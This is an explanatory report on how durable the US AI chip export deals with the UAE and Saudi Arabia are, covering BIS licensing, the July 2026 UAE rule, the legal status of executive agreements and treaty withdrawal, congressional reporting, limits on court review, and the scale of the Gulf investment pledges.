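# How long US AI chip deals can outlast the administration that made them

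## The AI chip deals made since 2025

A chip deal is an understanding in which the US executive branch allows exports of AI chips in return for investment, security promises or both. The second Trump administration has made its best-known chip deals with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. It announced the UAE deal in May 2025, approved chip sales to a national AI company in each country that November, and changed part of its export regulations in the UAE's favour in July 2026. Donald Trump's term ends in January 2029, but the data centres that will use the chips will take years to build and will need new chips for as long as they run. Much of what the Gulf states have bargained for therefore depends on the next administration.

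News coverage tends not to distinguish between announced plans, signed government agreements, exports licensed by Washington, and delivered chips, though the quantities involved can differ greatly. On 19 November 2025, the Saudi company Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, and hours later the US Commerce Department gave it permission to buy 35,000 (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*).

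### Chips, licences and the Bureau of Industry and Security

An AI chip is a processor built to train or run large AI models. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which does many simple calculations at once. Several of the Gulf deals involve the GB300, from the Blackwell generation of the American company Nvidia. Large data centres hold tens of thousands of these chips. Because electricity is so often the constraint, the industry states a site's size in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts) of power, and often leaves out the number of chips.

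The US government controls exports of these chips mainly because of China. Models trained on them have military and intelligence uses, and a buyer in a friendly country can ship the chips onward or rent out their computing power over the internet. An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item to a named foreign recipient, usually with conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues the licences for AI chips. The seller applies, and BIS reviews who will receive the chips and who will use them. It can then refuse, approve, or approve a limited number on terms. BIS also writes the regulations that determine who needs a licence. For the Gulf, it used its licensing power in 2025 and its power to write regulations in 2026.

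Those regulations sort countries into groups. Formally, the most powerful AI chips need a licence to go anywhere in the world, a requirement left over from the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule. But according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS currently requires licences only for shipments to country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau, wherever they operate. D:5 covers countries under US arms embargoes, including China, and D:4 covers countries that raise concerns about missile technology. The UAE was in D:4 until July 2026, which is why a data centre in Abu Dhabi needed a US licence for its chips when one in Norway, for example, did not.

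### What the governments announced in May 2025

On 15 May 2025, during a visit to Abu Dhabi, Trump joined the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, at the unveiling of a planned 5GW AI campus. The US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a ten-square-mile site, the largest of its kind outside the United States, that will begin with a 1GW data centre. The builder is G42, an AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. American companies are to help operate the campus. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025) lists OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank as G42's partners and gives 2026 as the deadline for the first 200MW.

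The security promises in the Commerce release are broad. The UAE promises to prevent diversion, the onward movement of chips to people who should not have them. The two governments will tighten the checks that data-centre operators make on their customers. Only American hyperscalers (the companies that run the largest cloud data centres) and approved cloud providers may use the computing power. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that American companies would operate the data centres. According to the Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, the UAE also agreed in return to cut AI ties with China and to invest in the American data centres of Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank.

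The campus builds on a framework called the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, but it is less clear what the two governments signed. According to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE-US* (2025), a press release on the visit, the governments "have agreed to establish" this framework on the basis of "a set of joint commitments". The 2026 Federal Register notice describes the two countries as entering into "a technology cooperation deal" in May 2025, which sounds more final. None of these accounts reproduces the commitments. They show that the UAE promised to protect American technology, but not the wording of the promise, how long it lasts, or what happens if the UAE breaks it.

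The figure commonly associated with the deal, a cap of 500,000 advanced chips a year on Emirati imports, comes from press reports at the time of the visit. Neither the Commerce release nor the Emirati one gives a chip quantity, so the figure is best treated as a reported term of a negotiation.

In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced a plan for about 27,000 GPUs and up to 84MW of computing capacity, or roughly 3 kilowatts per GPU. At that rate, the UAE's 5GW campus would hold about 1.6 million chips, a little over three years of imports at the reported ceiling. This estimate is rough, because chip generations use different amounts of power and announcements are not always clear about what counts as one chip, but it gives a sense of what the UAE would need from Washington to finish the campus, and over how long.

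Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) dates the launch of Saudi Arabia's Humain to the same month, May 2025. The Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, backs Humain. The company's American partners include Nvidia, AMD, Amazon's cloud business AWS, Qualcomm, Cisco, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Much like G42, Humain buys the chips, builds the data centres and is named on the American paperwork.

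### The November 2025 licences

The first chip numbers with legal force came six months later, when the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, visited Washington. During the visit, Musk announced a 500MW data centre with Humain that would run on Nvidia chips, and Humain gave its figure of 600,000 chips. The US Commerce Department approved the chip sales to G42 and Humain on the evening of 19 November, according to *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025).

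Under the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, each of the two firms may buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000" GB300s. The word "equivalent" implies that the firms could choose other models, although the statement gives no conversion rate. Both approvals depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the statement does not list. BIS was "engaging with the companies" about them, which suggests that some details were still open on the day of the announcement. The statement also mentions a US-Saudi AI partnership agreement alongside the Emirati one, but does not give its terms.

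In *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, a memo for the Middle East Institute, Soliman (2026) calls the approvals a core component of an American "compute diplomacy". That may be right as policy, but 35,000 chips is a small quantity, under 6 per cent of what Humain said it wanted and 7 per cent of one year's imports under the reported Emirati ceiling. At 3 kilowatts each, the chips would draw about 110MW, a little over half of the 200MW that the UAE had promised for 2026. G42 could not have filled even the first part of its campus on this licence alone. It would have needed more licences, for itself or for the American companies using the site, and BIS would have had to make a new decision on each.

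Limiting the first batch lets the US government test whether the buyer keeps to the conditions before many chips have left the country, and leaves it with later shipments to withhold. The Gulf firms, however, have to build for hundreds of thousands of chips when they have permission for only a few tens of thousands.

### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

For the UAE, that arrangement lasted less than eight months. On 10 July 2026 BIS issued a final rule that moved the country out of D:4, and out of a companion group for chemical and biological weapons, into A:5, a group made up largely of close American allies. That change alone would have ended the chip licence requirement for every buyer in the country, but the rule keeps the requirement for the UAE as a special case and lifts it for recipients on an approved list. The final recipient and every end user of the chips must be on the list, though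 a middleman need not be. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes this as an approval framework specific to each entity.

The list covers UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned corporations or government contractors unless BIS adds them by name. It also covers eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The only Emirati companies on it are G42 and its cloud business, Core42. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, is not on the list, but BIS says it "intends to favorably review" licence applications that involve MGX. Anyone else can ask to join, and the commerce secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser.

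*US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026), a Reuters report, described the change as a boost to relations between two allies, and for most of the listed recipients that description needs little qualification. But the approval for G42 and Core42 expires automatically on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. By that date they must "become U.S. companies" or apply again through the ordinary route. The rule does not define what would make an Emirati firm controlled by the country's national security adviser a US company. Five days after the rule came out, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors. That would be a natural first step, but it is unclear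 whether a minority sale would satisfy BIS. The deadline falls well within Trump's term, so the administration that wrote the condition will also judge whether G42 has met it.

The rule sets no limit on the number of chips, so G42, which the November licence capped at 35,000, can now import as many as Nvidia will sell it, at least until April. The rule also does not repeat the reporting requirements that Commerce attached to the November approvals. The separate rules against forbidden end uses and end users still apply, and BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE to watch for diversion. Any more detailed security promises G42 has made about the chips it now receives without a licence are not in the published regulation.

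The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) attributes the easing to the UAE's standing as a Major Defense Partner and its support during Operation Epic Fury, the American military operation against Iran in 2026. The rule mentions the May 2025 AI framework as something the new treatment is consistent with. The largest expansion of the chip deal to date was therefore part of a reward for help in a war, in a package that also covers military items and commercial satellites. This ties chip access to the general state of relations between the two countries, which could make it more or less durable than an AI framework would, depending on how those relations go.

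The rule covers only the UAE. It gives Saudi Arabia no approved list, and Humain's known permission is still for 35,000 chips.

### Construction and deliveries up to December 2026

Work on Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus, began in 2025 at a planned cost of $30 billion. In late October 2026, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still listed the first 200MW as expected in 2026, as the ambassador had 17 months earlier. The schedule for that part seems to have held, or at least nobody has publicly changed it.

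The other four gigawatts are in more doubt because of the war with Iran, which began in February 2026, rather than because of export policy. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two AWS data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and included a map of its location. Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters in September that the UAE was revising its plans. According to the account carried by The Straits Times, the first phase will go ahead with added protection from air attack, while the rest will probably become a network of sites across the country, some of them underground. G42 said that work was progressing as planned. Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a final design, or how the changes would affect cost and timing. The changes matter for the deal's durability because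 a slower, more scattered campus will need chips later, so more of its imports will fall after January 2029.

The clearest evidence of working hardware comes from Saudi Arabia and involves AMD's chips, not Nvidia's. In August 2026, Humain, AMD and Cisco announced that systems using AMD's MI355X chip were live there and serving customers, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). This is the companies' own claim. *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026) adds that an AWS cloud project in the country was due to launch before the end of the year.

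Humain's October plan with Nvidia is further off. The first of its 27,000 GPUs were to be installed in the last quarter of 2026, with large-scale deployment only from the middle of 2027. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50MW of the new capacity is for an American customer that Humain did not name. The whole plan would fit within the 35,000 chips licensed in 2025, unless Humain has already used much of that allowance elsewhere. It is also less than a twentieth of the 600,000 chips that Humain talked about a year earlier.

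The public record is weakest on deliveries. The November statement and the July rule both cover permissions, and neither gives the number of chips shipped. The July rule may make that number harder to establish for the UAE, because shipments to approved recipients no longer involve licences that could be counted.

The departure of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, in November 2026 created new uncertainty because he had personal ties to Gulf leaders. Soliman told Hancock that the existing arrangements were "pretty solid and institutional" and rested on agreements between governments. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace expected Nvidia to honour its Gulf contracts, with closer checks on how customers use the chips and fewer showy announcements. Neither analyst predicted a cancellation, and there is no sign of one so far, though Nvidia's willingness to sell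 was never the least certain part of these deals. Members of Congress took the upheaval as a reason to press for chip-control bills.

### The American AI Exports Program

The Gulf deals grew out of state visits and were tailored to each country. The administration also has a general scheme, the American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered in July 2025. Under the program, groups of American companies can propose complete packages for foreign buyers, from chips and data centres to AI models and applications. The government helps the selected groups with financing and diplomacy.

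The programme standardises only what American industry offers. It does not supply a model agreement between governments, with fixed promises on security or investment, and a package still needs whatever export licences the regulations require. The July 2026 rule for the UAE refers to the May 2025 framework but does not mention the programme. If BIS wanted a template for the next partner, it would more likely use its approved list for the UAE, which is already in the regulations and which BIS could adapt for Saudi Arabia.

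| Date | Deal or step | Parties | Published text | Chip quantity | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | AI Acceleration Partnership and 5GW campus | US and UAE governments; G42 and its partners | Press releases that summarise the commitments | None official; press reports of 500,000 a year | First 1GW under construction, with 200MW due in 2026; the rest under revision |
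| By November 2025 | US-Saudi AI partnership | US and Saudi governments | Mention in a Commerce statement, without terms | None in that statement | In place |
| 19 November 2025 | Humain's purchase plan | Humain, Nvidia | Company announcement | 600,000 | A plan, mostly without known licences |
| 19 November 2025 | Export approval for G42 | Commerce Department, G42 | Short statement; conditions not listed | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents | Largely overtaken by the July 2026 rule |
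| 19 November 2025 | Export approval for Humain | Commerce Department, Humain | The same statement | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents | Licensed; number delivered not stated |
| 10 July 2026 | Licence-free access for approved recipients in the UAE | BIS; UAE government, G42, Core42, eight US companies | Full rule in the Federal Register | No limit | In force; G42 and Core42 approvals expire on 6 April 2027 |
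| August 2026 | AMD systems in Saudi Arabia | Humain, AMD, Cisco | Company announcement | Not stated | Live, according to the companies |
| October 2026 | 84MW expansion | Humain, Nvidia | Company announcement | About 27,000 GPUs | Phased start from late 2026; large scale from mid-2027 |

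## How far the deals depend on the president's discretion

The Trump administration made the chip deals without asking Congress to approve them. Officials negotiated the promises abroad, and the Commerce Department then used export powers that Congress had already given the executive. How firm the deals are therefore depends on the law governing promises between governments and on US export law. Export law matters more in practice, because chips can be shipped without a binding promise between governments but not without permission under the export rules.

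### Four forms of American commitment

In US law, a treaty is a binding international agreement that two-thirds of the senators present have voted to approve. The president negotiates it and, after the vote, decides whether to ratify it. Presidents now make most binding international agreements as executive agreements, which do not need that vote. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, the State Department recognises three sources of authority for an executive agreement: a treaty the Senate has already approved, a statute, or the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution.

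An agreement approved by statute needs majorities in both chambers. Congress can authorise agreements on a subject in advance or vote on a finished text, as it does with large trade agreements. The same law often changes American rules to match the agreement. A president who withdraws from the agreement cannot repeal that law, so part of the deal may stay in effect.

An agreement that relies on Article II alone needs only the president's consent. Recent examples include the US-Ukraine Reconstruction Investment Fund and agreements on the status of American forces in Ecuador and Paraguay. The Supreme Court has upheld some such agreements that settled claims against foreign countries, but the courts have said little about how far the power extends.

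A nonbinding instrument records what governments intend to do without creating a duty under international law. Abandoning one may damage relations, but it is not a legal breach. Nonbinding instruments are also easier to make. An agency must consult the State Department before concluding a binding agreement but does not need the department's authorisation for a nonbinding one, according to *International Commitments* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

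| Form | Who must consent on the American side | Who can end it for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators present | In practice the president, by giving whatever notice the treaty requires; Congress can override its effect in domestic law |
| Agreement approved by statute | The president and majorities in both chambers | Usually the president, though lawyers dispute this for trade agreements; only Congress can repeal the law that carries it out |
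| Executive agreement on the president's own powers | The president | The president or a successor, on the agreement's terms |
| Nonbinding instrument | The president, or an agency acting for the executive | The president or a successor, at any time |

### Presidents have left treaties without the Senate

Treaties are hard to enter because they need a Senate vote, but that requirement has not made them hard to leave. The Constitution has no procedure for ending a treaty.

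In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court left open whether a president can end a treaty alone. Jimmy Carter had announced that he would end the 1954 mutual defence treaty with Taiwan as part of his recognition of the government in Beijing. The treaty let either side leave on a year's notice. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, arguing that Carter needed the consent of the Senate or of Congress as a whole. They won in the district court and lost on appeal, and the Supreme Court then ordered the lower courts to dismiss the case. Four justices considered it a political question, meaning one that the elected branches have to settle between themselves. Lewis Powell thought the suit premature because Congress had not formally confronted the president. Only William Brennan would have upheld Carter's action on its merits, and he relied on the president's power to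 recognise foreign governments, which most treaty withdrawals do not involve.

The decision therefore did not establish that a president may end a treaty alone, but it left later presidents with little to fear from the courts. In December 2001 George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted missile defences and which the Senate had approved by 88 to 2. Thirty-two members of the House sued, and a federal district court dismissed their case. In February 2019 Trump gave notice of withdrawal from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, after years of American complaints that Russia had built a missile the treaty banned. The Senate had approved that treaty by 93 to 5. In both cases a Republican president ended a treaty that an earlier Republican had signed, so partners could not have relied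 on a president from the same party to keep a treaty either.

These treaties did give the other side warning before the US withdrew. Taiwan had a year, and Moscow had six months in each of the other cases. The ABM and INF treaties also required the withdrawing side to explain which extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. Such terms would give some protection to a country with billions of dollars in half-built data centres, though much less than people tend to expect from a treaty.

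Congress has tried to go further in one case, with a December 2023 law that bars the president from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Lawyers disagree about whether Congress has the power to impose such a rule, and *Goldwater* suggests that a court might avoid ruling on the question.

### Where the chip deals fall

The administration has not submitted the Emirati or Saudi AI framework to the Senate as a treaty, and neither appears to rest on a statute approving its terms. Each is therefore either an executive agreement based on the president's own powers or a nonbinding instrument. The documents the governments have published read much more like nonbinding instruments.

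The American text of the UAE deal is the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, a four-paragraph press release that matches the Emirati one. The United States is to "facilitate deeper technology cooperation", and the two governments are to make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in America. Neither release includes a procedure for disputes or terms for leaving. The Congressional Research Service's older briefing, *International Agreements (Part III)*, notes that State Department regulations excluded arrangements without "precision and specificity" from the duty to report binding agreements. The only precise details in the Commerce release are the size of the campus and a 30-day deadline for setting up a working group.

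Even that deadline seems to have mattered little. The group held its first interagency meeting on 26 March 2026, ten months after the announcement, according to a State Department release reproduced in UAE Preferred's *US UAE AI Acceleration Working Group Deepens Ironclad Partnership*. The governments may have set up the group on paper much earlier, but the chip sales did not depend on it. The Commerce Department had approved sales to G42 four months before the meeting.

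There may be a firmer document than the release. *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, said the two countries had "signed" an AI agreement, which sounds firmer than either official release. A signed text could include a termination clause, state that its terms are binding, or disclaim any legal effect. Neither government has published one, so its legal status is uncertain.

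On 18 November 2025 the United States and Saudi Arabia announced a memorandum of understanding devoted entirely to AI, according to Washington Technology's *US and Saudi Arabia commit to new AI agreement* (2025). The joint statement, published in Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, the US Issue Joint Statement on the Strategic Artificial Intelligence*, mentions the supply of advanced semiconductors alongside data centres, training and investment. The statement describes the partnership but does not reproduce the memorandum, which is not public. The memorandum's title does not show whether it is binding, because American agencies have used "memorandum of understanding" for both binding and nonbinding texts.

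The same two governments' agreements on other subjects offer a better clue. At the same summit, their energy ministers signed a declaration that talks on civil nuclear cooperation were complete. The House Republican Policy Committee's *U.S.-Saudi Arabia Partnership* says this will probably lead to a "123 agreement", named after a section of the Atomic Energy Act, which would be legally binding and would have to go before Congress. The Congressional Research Service also lists executive agreements with Saudi Arabia on vehicle safety standards and customs enforcement, which are binding. For AI chips, the two governments have announced a memorandum but have not published its terms.

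Making the deals nonbinding fits the administration's wider practice. A former White House and State Department science official told the American Institute of Physics that the administration's technology memoranda with Japan and South Korea have much in common with earlier nonbinding cooperation documents. The president also does not need a binding agreement to deliver chips, because the executive already has the power to license them. At least one federal appeals court has accepted that a president may make nonbinding commitments even to foreign companies if they are consistent with his domestic powers.

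The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes the standards in the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement of April 2024 as "binding". They cover cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI. Despite its name, the agreement underpins a $1.5 billion partnership between two companies, Microsoft and G42, and the two governments' role was to be closely consulted. It may well bind the companies to protect the technology, but it gives the UAE no claim on a future American administration for more chips.

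### Whether Congress received the texts

Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act in 1972 to stop presidents from making foreign commitments without its knowledge. The Act originally required the State Department to send Congress the text of every executive agreement within 60 days of its taking effect, but it didn't cover nonbinding commitments. An amendment that took effect in September 2023 closed part of that gap. Every month, the department must now send Congress the binding agreements and "qualifying" nonbinding instruments that the government finalised the month before, with the legal authority for each. It must also publish most of them within 120 days of their taking effect.

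A nonbinding instrument qualifies if it could reasonably have a significant impact on American foreign policy. The department weighs, among other things, the instrument's importance to relations with the other country and the degree of congressional or public interest. The UAE and Saudi frameworks seem to meet this test easily. The regulation, published as *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal rules, applies to every agency that negotiates such texts, including Commerce, which led on chips. It exempts instruments made under military or intelligence authority, but a partnership on commercial data centres is hard to fit within that exemption.

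It is unclear whether the department reported the two frameworks. The State Department's *Information described in 1 USC 112b(a)(1)(A)(iii) and (B)(iii)* (2026) lists the nonbinding instruments that the department reported on 30 January 2026 as having taken effect. None of the twelve is with the UAE or Saudi Arabia. Five concern the transfer of migrants to third countries and five health programmes. Another is a joint fact sheet from a meeting of American and Australian ministers, which suggests that a text can be reportable without looking much like an agreement.

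The absence of the chip deals from that list proves little, though. The Emirati framework dates from May 2025, so it belonged in the June 2025 report, and the Saudi memorandum belonged in the report for December, but the department is often late. GAO found that it had reported 90 of 311 agreements and instruments late between October 2023 and March 2025, by an average of 2.3 monthly cycles. It missed the 120-day deadline for publication about half the time. The published texts and legal authorities are spread across four web pages that can't be searched together by country or subject, so it is hard to tell whether a text is missing or just hard to find.

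Two gaps in the law could also keep important terms hidden. The Act expressly requires officials to write down binding oral agreements, but it appears not to require this for nonbinding ones. If an official agreed to a yearly chip quota with the UAE in conversation, the agreement might not have to be reported. The Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 1—General Provisions*, also exempts from publication the technical details of a project under another agreement. This could cover a security plan for the Abu Dhabi campus, but only if the department had published the main agreement.

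Regardless of its own judgment, the State Department must also give Congress the text of a nonbinding instrument if the chair or most senior minority member of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee or the House Foreign Affairs Committee writes to the secretary of state about it. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate committee used such a letter to request the administration's arrangements with El Salvador on detaining people removed from the United States, and the department supplied the diplomatic notes in its May report. One letter from the opposition could therefore oblige the department to hand over a written text of the Emirati commitments, if there is one, but it would not give Congress any power to reject them.

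### How BIS grants and revokes a licence

The legal authority over chip exports comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which leaves most decisions to the executive. The sections in the U.S. Code's *Administration of export controls* require the commerce secretary to set up a licensing procedure that involves other agencies. They also set one firm limit by requiring the secretary to deny an export that would significantly harm the American defence industrial base, for example by making an American product scarcer for the Defense Department. The Act does not entitle a friendly country to a licence, however much that country has invested.

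The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets out the steps for reviewing an exporter's application in *Part 750*. Within nine days of registering the application, BIS has to handle it alone, return it or refer it to other agencies, chiefly the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. Those agencies then have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. An agency that recommends denial must give legal reasons, and if an agency doesn't respond in time, BIS assumes it consents.

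If the agencies disagree on an application, it goes to an interagency Operating Committee, whose chair decides. A dissenting agency can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which decides by majority vote, and then to the Export Administration Review Board, which the commerce secretary chairs. The last appeal is to the president. BIS must decide an application or send it to the president within 90 days, but several things pause the count, including a request for assurances from the foreign government. The Defense Department can therefore delay a chip sale and force the president to take responsibility for it, but it cannot stop a sale that the president wants.

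A licence limits the quantity and value of the goods and generally lasts four years. BIS can grant a longer period for reasons such as a multi-year project. Commerce did not give an expiry date in its brief statement on the November 2025 approvals for G42 and Humain. If the approvals were ordinary four-year licences starting that month, they would run until November 2029, about ten months into the next president's term.

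Under section 750.8 of the regulations, BIS can revise, suspend or revoke any licence, in whole or in part, "without notice", even if the buyer has done nothing wrong. It can also stop a shipment at any stage and order the carrier to unload or return chips that are already on their way. When BIS reworded the section in 2011, it explained in the Federal Register notice *Export Administration Regulations* that it could also revoke a licence to prevent exports in which the United States later acquired an interest, "including a foreign policy interest". A new president's view that the Gulf should have fewer chips would presumably count as such an interest.

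Before refusing a licence, BIS must tell the applicant the legal basis for the refusal, suggest any changes that might make approval possible, and allow 20 days for a reply. The holder of an existing licence has no such right to a warning, even though it may have signed contracts and begun construction because it had the licence. However, section 750.8 deals with shipments and contains no procedure for recovering chips from a working data centre. The risk is therefore mainly to future deliveries, which make up most of the total for the Gulf projects.

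The July 2026 rule moved G42 and the other approved recipients in the UAE out of this licensing system for as long as their approvals last, so BIS cannot end their access by revoking a licence. It can still amend the rule, and need only notify one committee in each chamber of Congress beforehand and explain its reasons. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* sets no minimum notice period and does not give the committees a veto. To end the UAE's new position, BIS would have to change a published regulation, which is more visible than revoking a licence, but the position is no less dependent on the executive.

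When Washington lifted the licence requirement, it also appears to have released G42 from the security and reporting conditions on its November 2025 approval. Under section 750.7, the conditions on a licence stop binding the exporter and the foreign buyer once the same goods can go to that buyer without a licence. Unless a contract or an unpublished agreement contains the same promises, Washington can no longer legally enforce them.

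### Why a court is unlikely to help

Most American businesses that lose a federal licence can turn to the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies must act. An agency ordinarily must give a licence holder written notice and a chance to comply before it revokes the licence. It must normally ask for public comments before it changes a regulation. A court can overturn a decision that is arbitrary or ignores the evidence.

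Almost none of this applies to export controls, because the 2018 Act exempts the functions that the executive carries out under it from all of those provisions, apart from certain enforcement proceedings. The Export Administration Act of 1979 had a similar exemption, as the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* (2000) shows. Congress has long preferred to let the executive act quickly on exports, even if that leaves companies with little recourse.

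A company can still argue that an official violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded the powers in the statute, but such claims rarely succeed. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that BIS had put on a list of restricted firms over allegations of forced labour. Because of the exemption, the company could not get ordinary court review of the decision. It had to show that BIS had violated a clear and mandatory limit in the Act, and it did not persuade the court that it was likely to succeed. Humain would face much the same difficulty if BIS revoked its licence on foreign policy grounds, which the regulations expressly allow. Even a successful lawsuit would take time, and a data centre without chips would lose money in the meantime.

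The exemption also protects the deals, because a competitor or advocacy group that thinks BIS was reckless to approve exports to G42 cannot use the Administrative Procedure Act to make it defend its reasoning in court. Without such review, the current administration was able to approve the exports quickly, and the next one could stop them just as fast.

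## What the investment pledges and revenue shares bind anyone to do

The Gulf governments have offered security promises and investment pledges in return for chips. A pledge is a stated intention to invest a given sum in the United States. The two largest announced alongside the chip deals are $1.4 trillion from the UAE and $600 billion from Saudi Arabia, which the Saudis later raised to nearly $1 trillion. For sales to China, the administration has tried to charge more directly by taking a percentage of the chips' value. This is easier to collect than a pledged investment but also easier to challenge in court.

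### Who promised what

The White House announced the Emirati pledge in March 2025, after Sheikh Tahnoun visited Washington. It runs for ten years and covers broad areas such as AI infrastructure, energy and manufacturing. Seven months later the UAE had still not broken it down into specific projects, according to NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025), a syndicated Bloomberg report.

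It is also unclear which Emirati institution owes the money. According to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.S.-U.A.E. AI Collaboration Leaps Forward*, Howard Lutnick and Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, signed the May 2025 agreement to build the Abu Dhabi campus. Mubadala would be an obvious source of capital for the pledge, but the campus agreement does not by itself commit the fund to invest in America.

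In January 2025, Mohammed bin Salman told Trump by phone that Saudi Arabia wanted to expand its investment and trade with the United States by $600 billion over four years. Including trade makes the pledge much easier to meet, because ordinary purchases count. The deals announced in Riyadh that May came to about $283 billion, half of it from a $142 billion letter of intent on defence. The Saudi company DataVolt's plan to put $20 billion into American data centres and energy is closer to what most people would call investment.

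In November 2025 the Saudi crown prince raised the pledge to nearly $1 trillion, but it is unclear whether he also moved the deadline. On the original terms, the four years end in January 2029, the same month as Trump's term, so the pledge would not carry over to the next president.

Neither Gulf government has published a list of what counts toward its investment pledge, a yearly schedule or a penalty for falling short. If the money does not come, the United States has no claim to take to a court or an arbitrator and can only respond by withholding something else, such as chips.

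### The pledges against the money available

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | $1.4 trillion over ten years | $600 billion over four years, later nearly $1 trillion |
| Average per year | $140 billion | $150 billion, or about $250 billion if the larger sum has the same deadline |
| Annual GDP, roughly | $550 billion | A little over $1 trillion |
| Assets of all state-owned investors | $2.9 trillion | $2.2 trillion |
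| Worldwide spending by the main funds in 2025 | $56.5 billion (Mubadala, ADIA and ADQ) | $36.2 billion (Public Investment Fund) |

To meet its pledge, the UAE would have to send about a quarter of its GDP to the United States every year for a decade. The table's figure for the UAE's savings, $2.9 trillion, comes from Gulf News' *Sovereign wealth funds pour $66 billion into AI*, and the pledge would take about half of that. But some of those savings are already in American shares and bonds, and moving them into other American assets would bring no new money into the United States.

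Saudi Arabia has less room to meet its pledges. The business newsletter EnterpriseAM, which is also the source for the funds' 2025 spending, puts the assets of the Public Investment Fund (PIF) at $1.2 trillion, while MEED's *Beyond oil* gives $941 billion. The larger pledge would take most of the fund's assets by the first estimate and all of them by the second.

Recent spending is a better guide than assets to what the funds can invest, since they can't sell everything they own. Global SWF, a consultancy that tracks state-owned investors, counted a record $278 billion of deals worldwide in 2025 in its *2026 Annual Report* (2026). Spread evenly over their terms, the Emirati pledge and the original Saudi one would require investing $290 billion a year in the United States alone. Reuters' *US AI Boom Drew Half of All Sovereign Wealth Fund Investments* (2026) reports that sovereign wealth funds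 and public pension funds from all countries put $132 billion into the United States that year, less than the UAE would have to invest annually by itself.

Direct investors from the Middle East spent at most about $20 billion on buying, starting or expanding American businesses in 2025, a seventh of one year's share of the Emirati pledge. *New Foreign Direct Investment in the United States, 2025* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Economic Analysis, puts such spending by all foreign investors at $232.2 billion, of which Europe, Canada and the Asia-Pacific region supplied about $212 billion. The remainder also includes anything spent by investors from Latin America and Africa. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2025) valued all direct investment in the United States from the Middle East at $38 billion at the end of 2024, down from $53 billion a year earlier.

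These statistics miss some Gulf money. Direct investment generally means a stake of at least 10 per cent, and sovereign funds often buy less. The figures for total holdings also usually assign an investment to the country of the immediate parent company. *Direct Investment by Country and Industry, 2025* (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026) shows that investors from elsewhere ultimately own much of what appears to come from the Netherlands and Luxembourg. The statistics may also miss deals that have not closed. About 80 per cent of the PIF's spending in 2025 went on its part in the purchase of Electronic Arts, a Californian video game company, a deal that had not closed by the end of the year.

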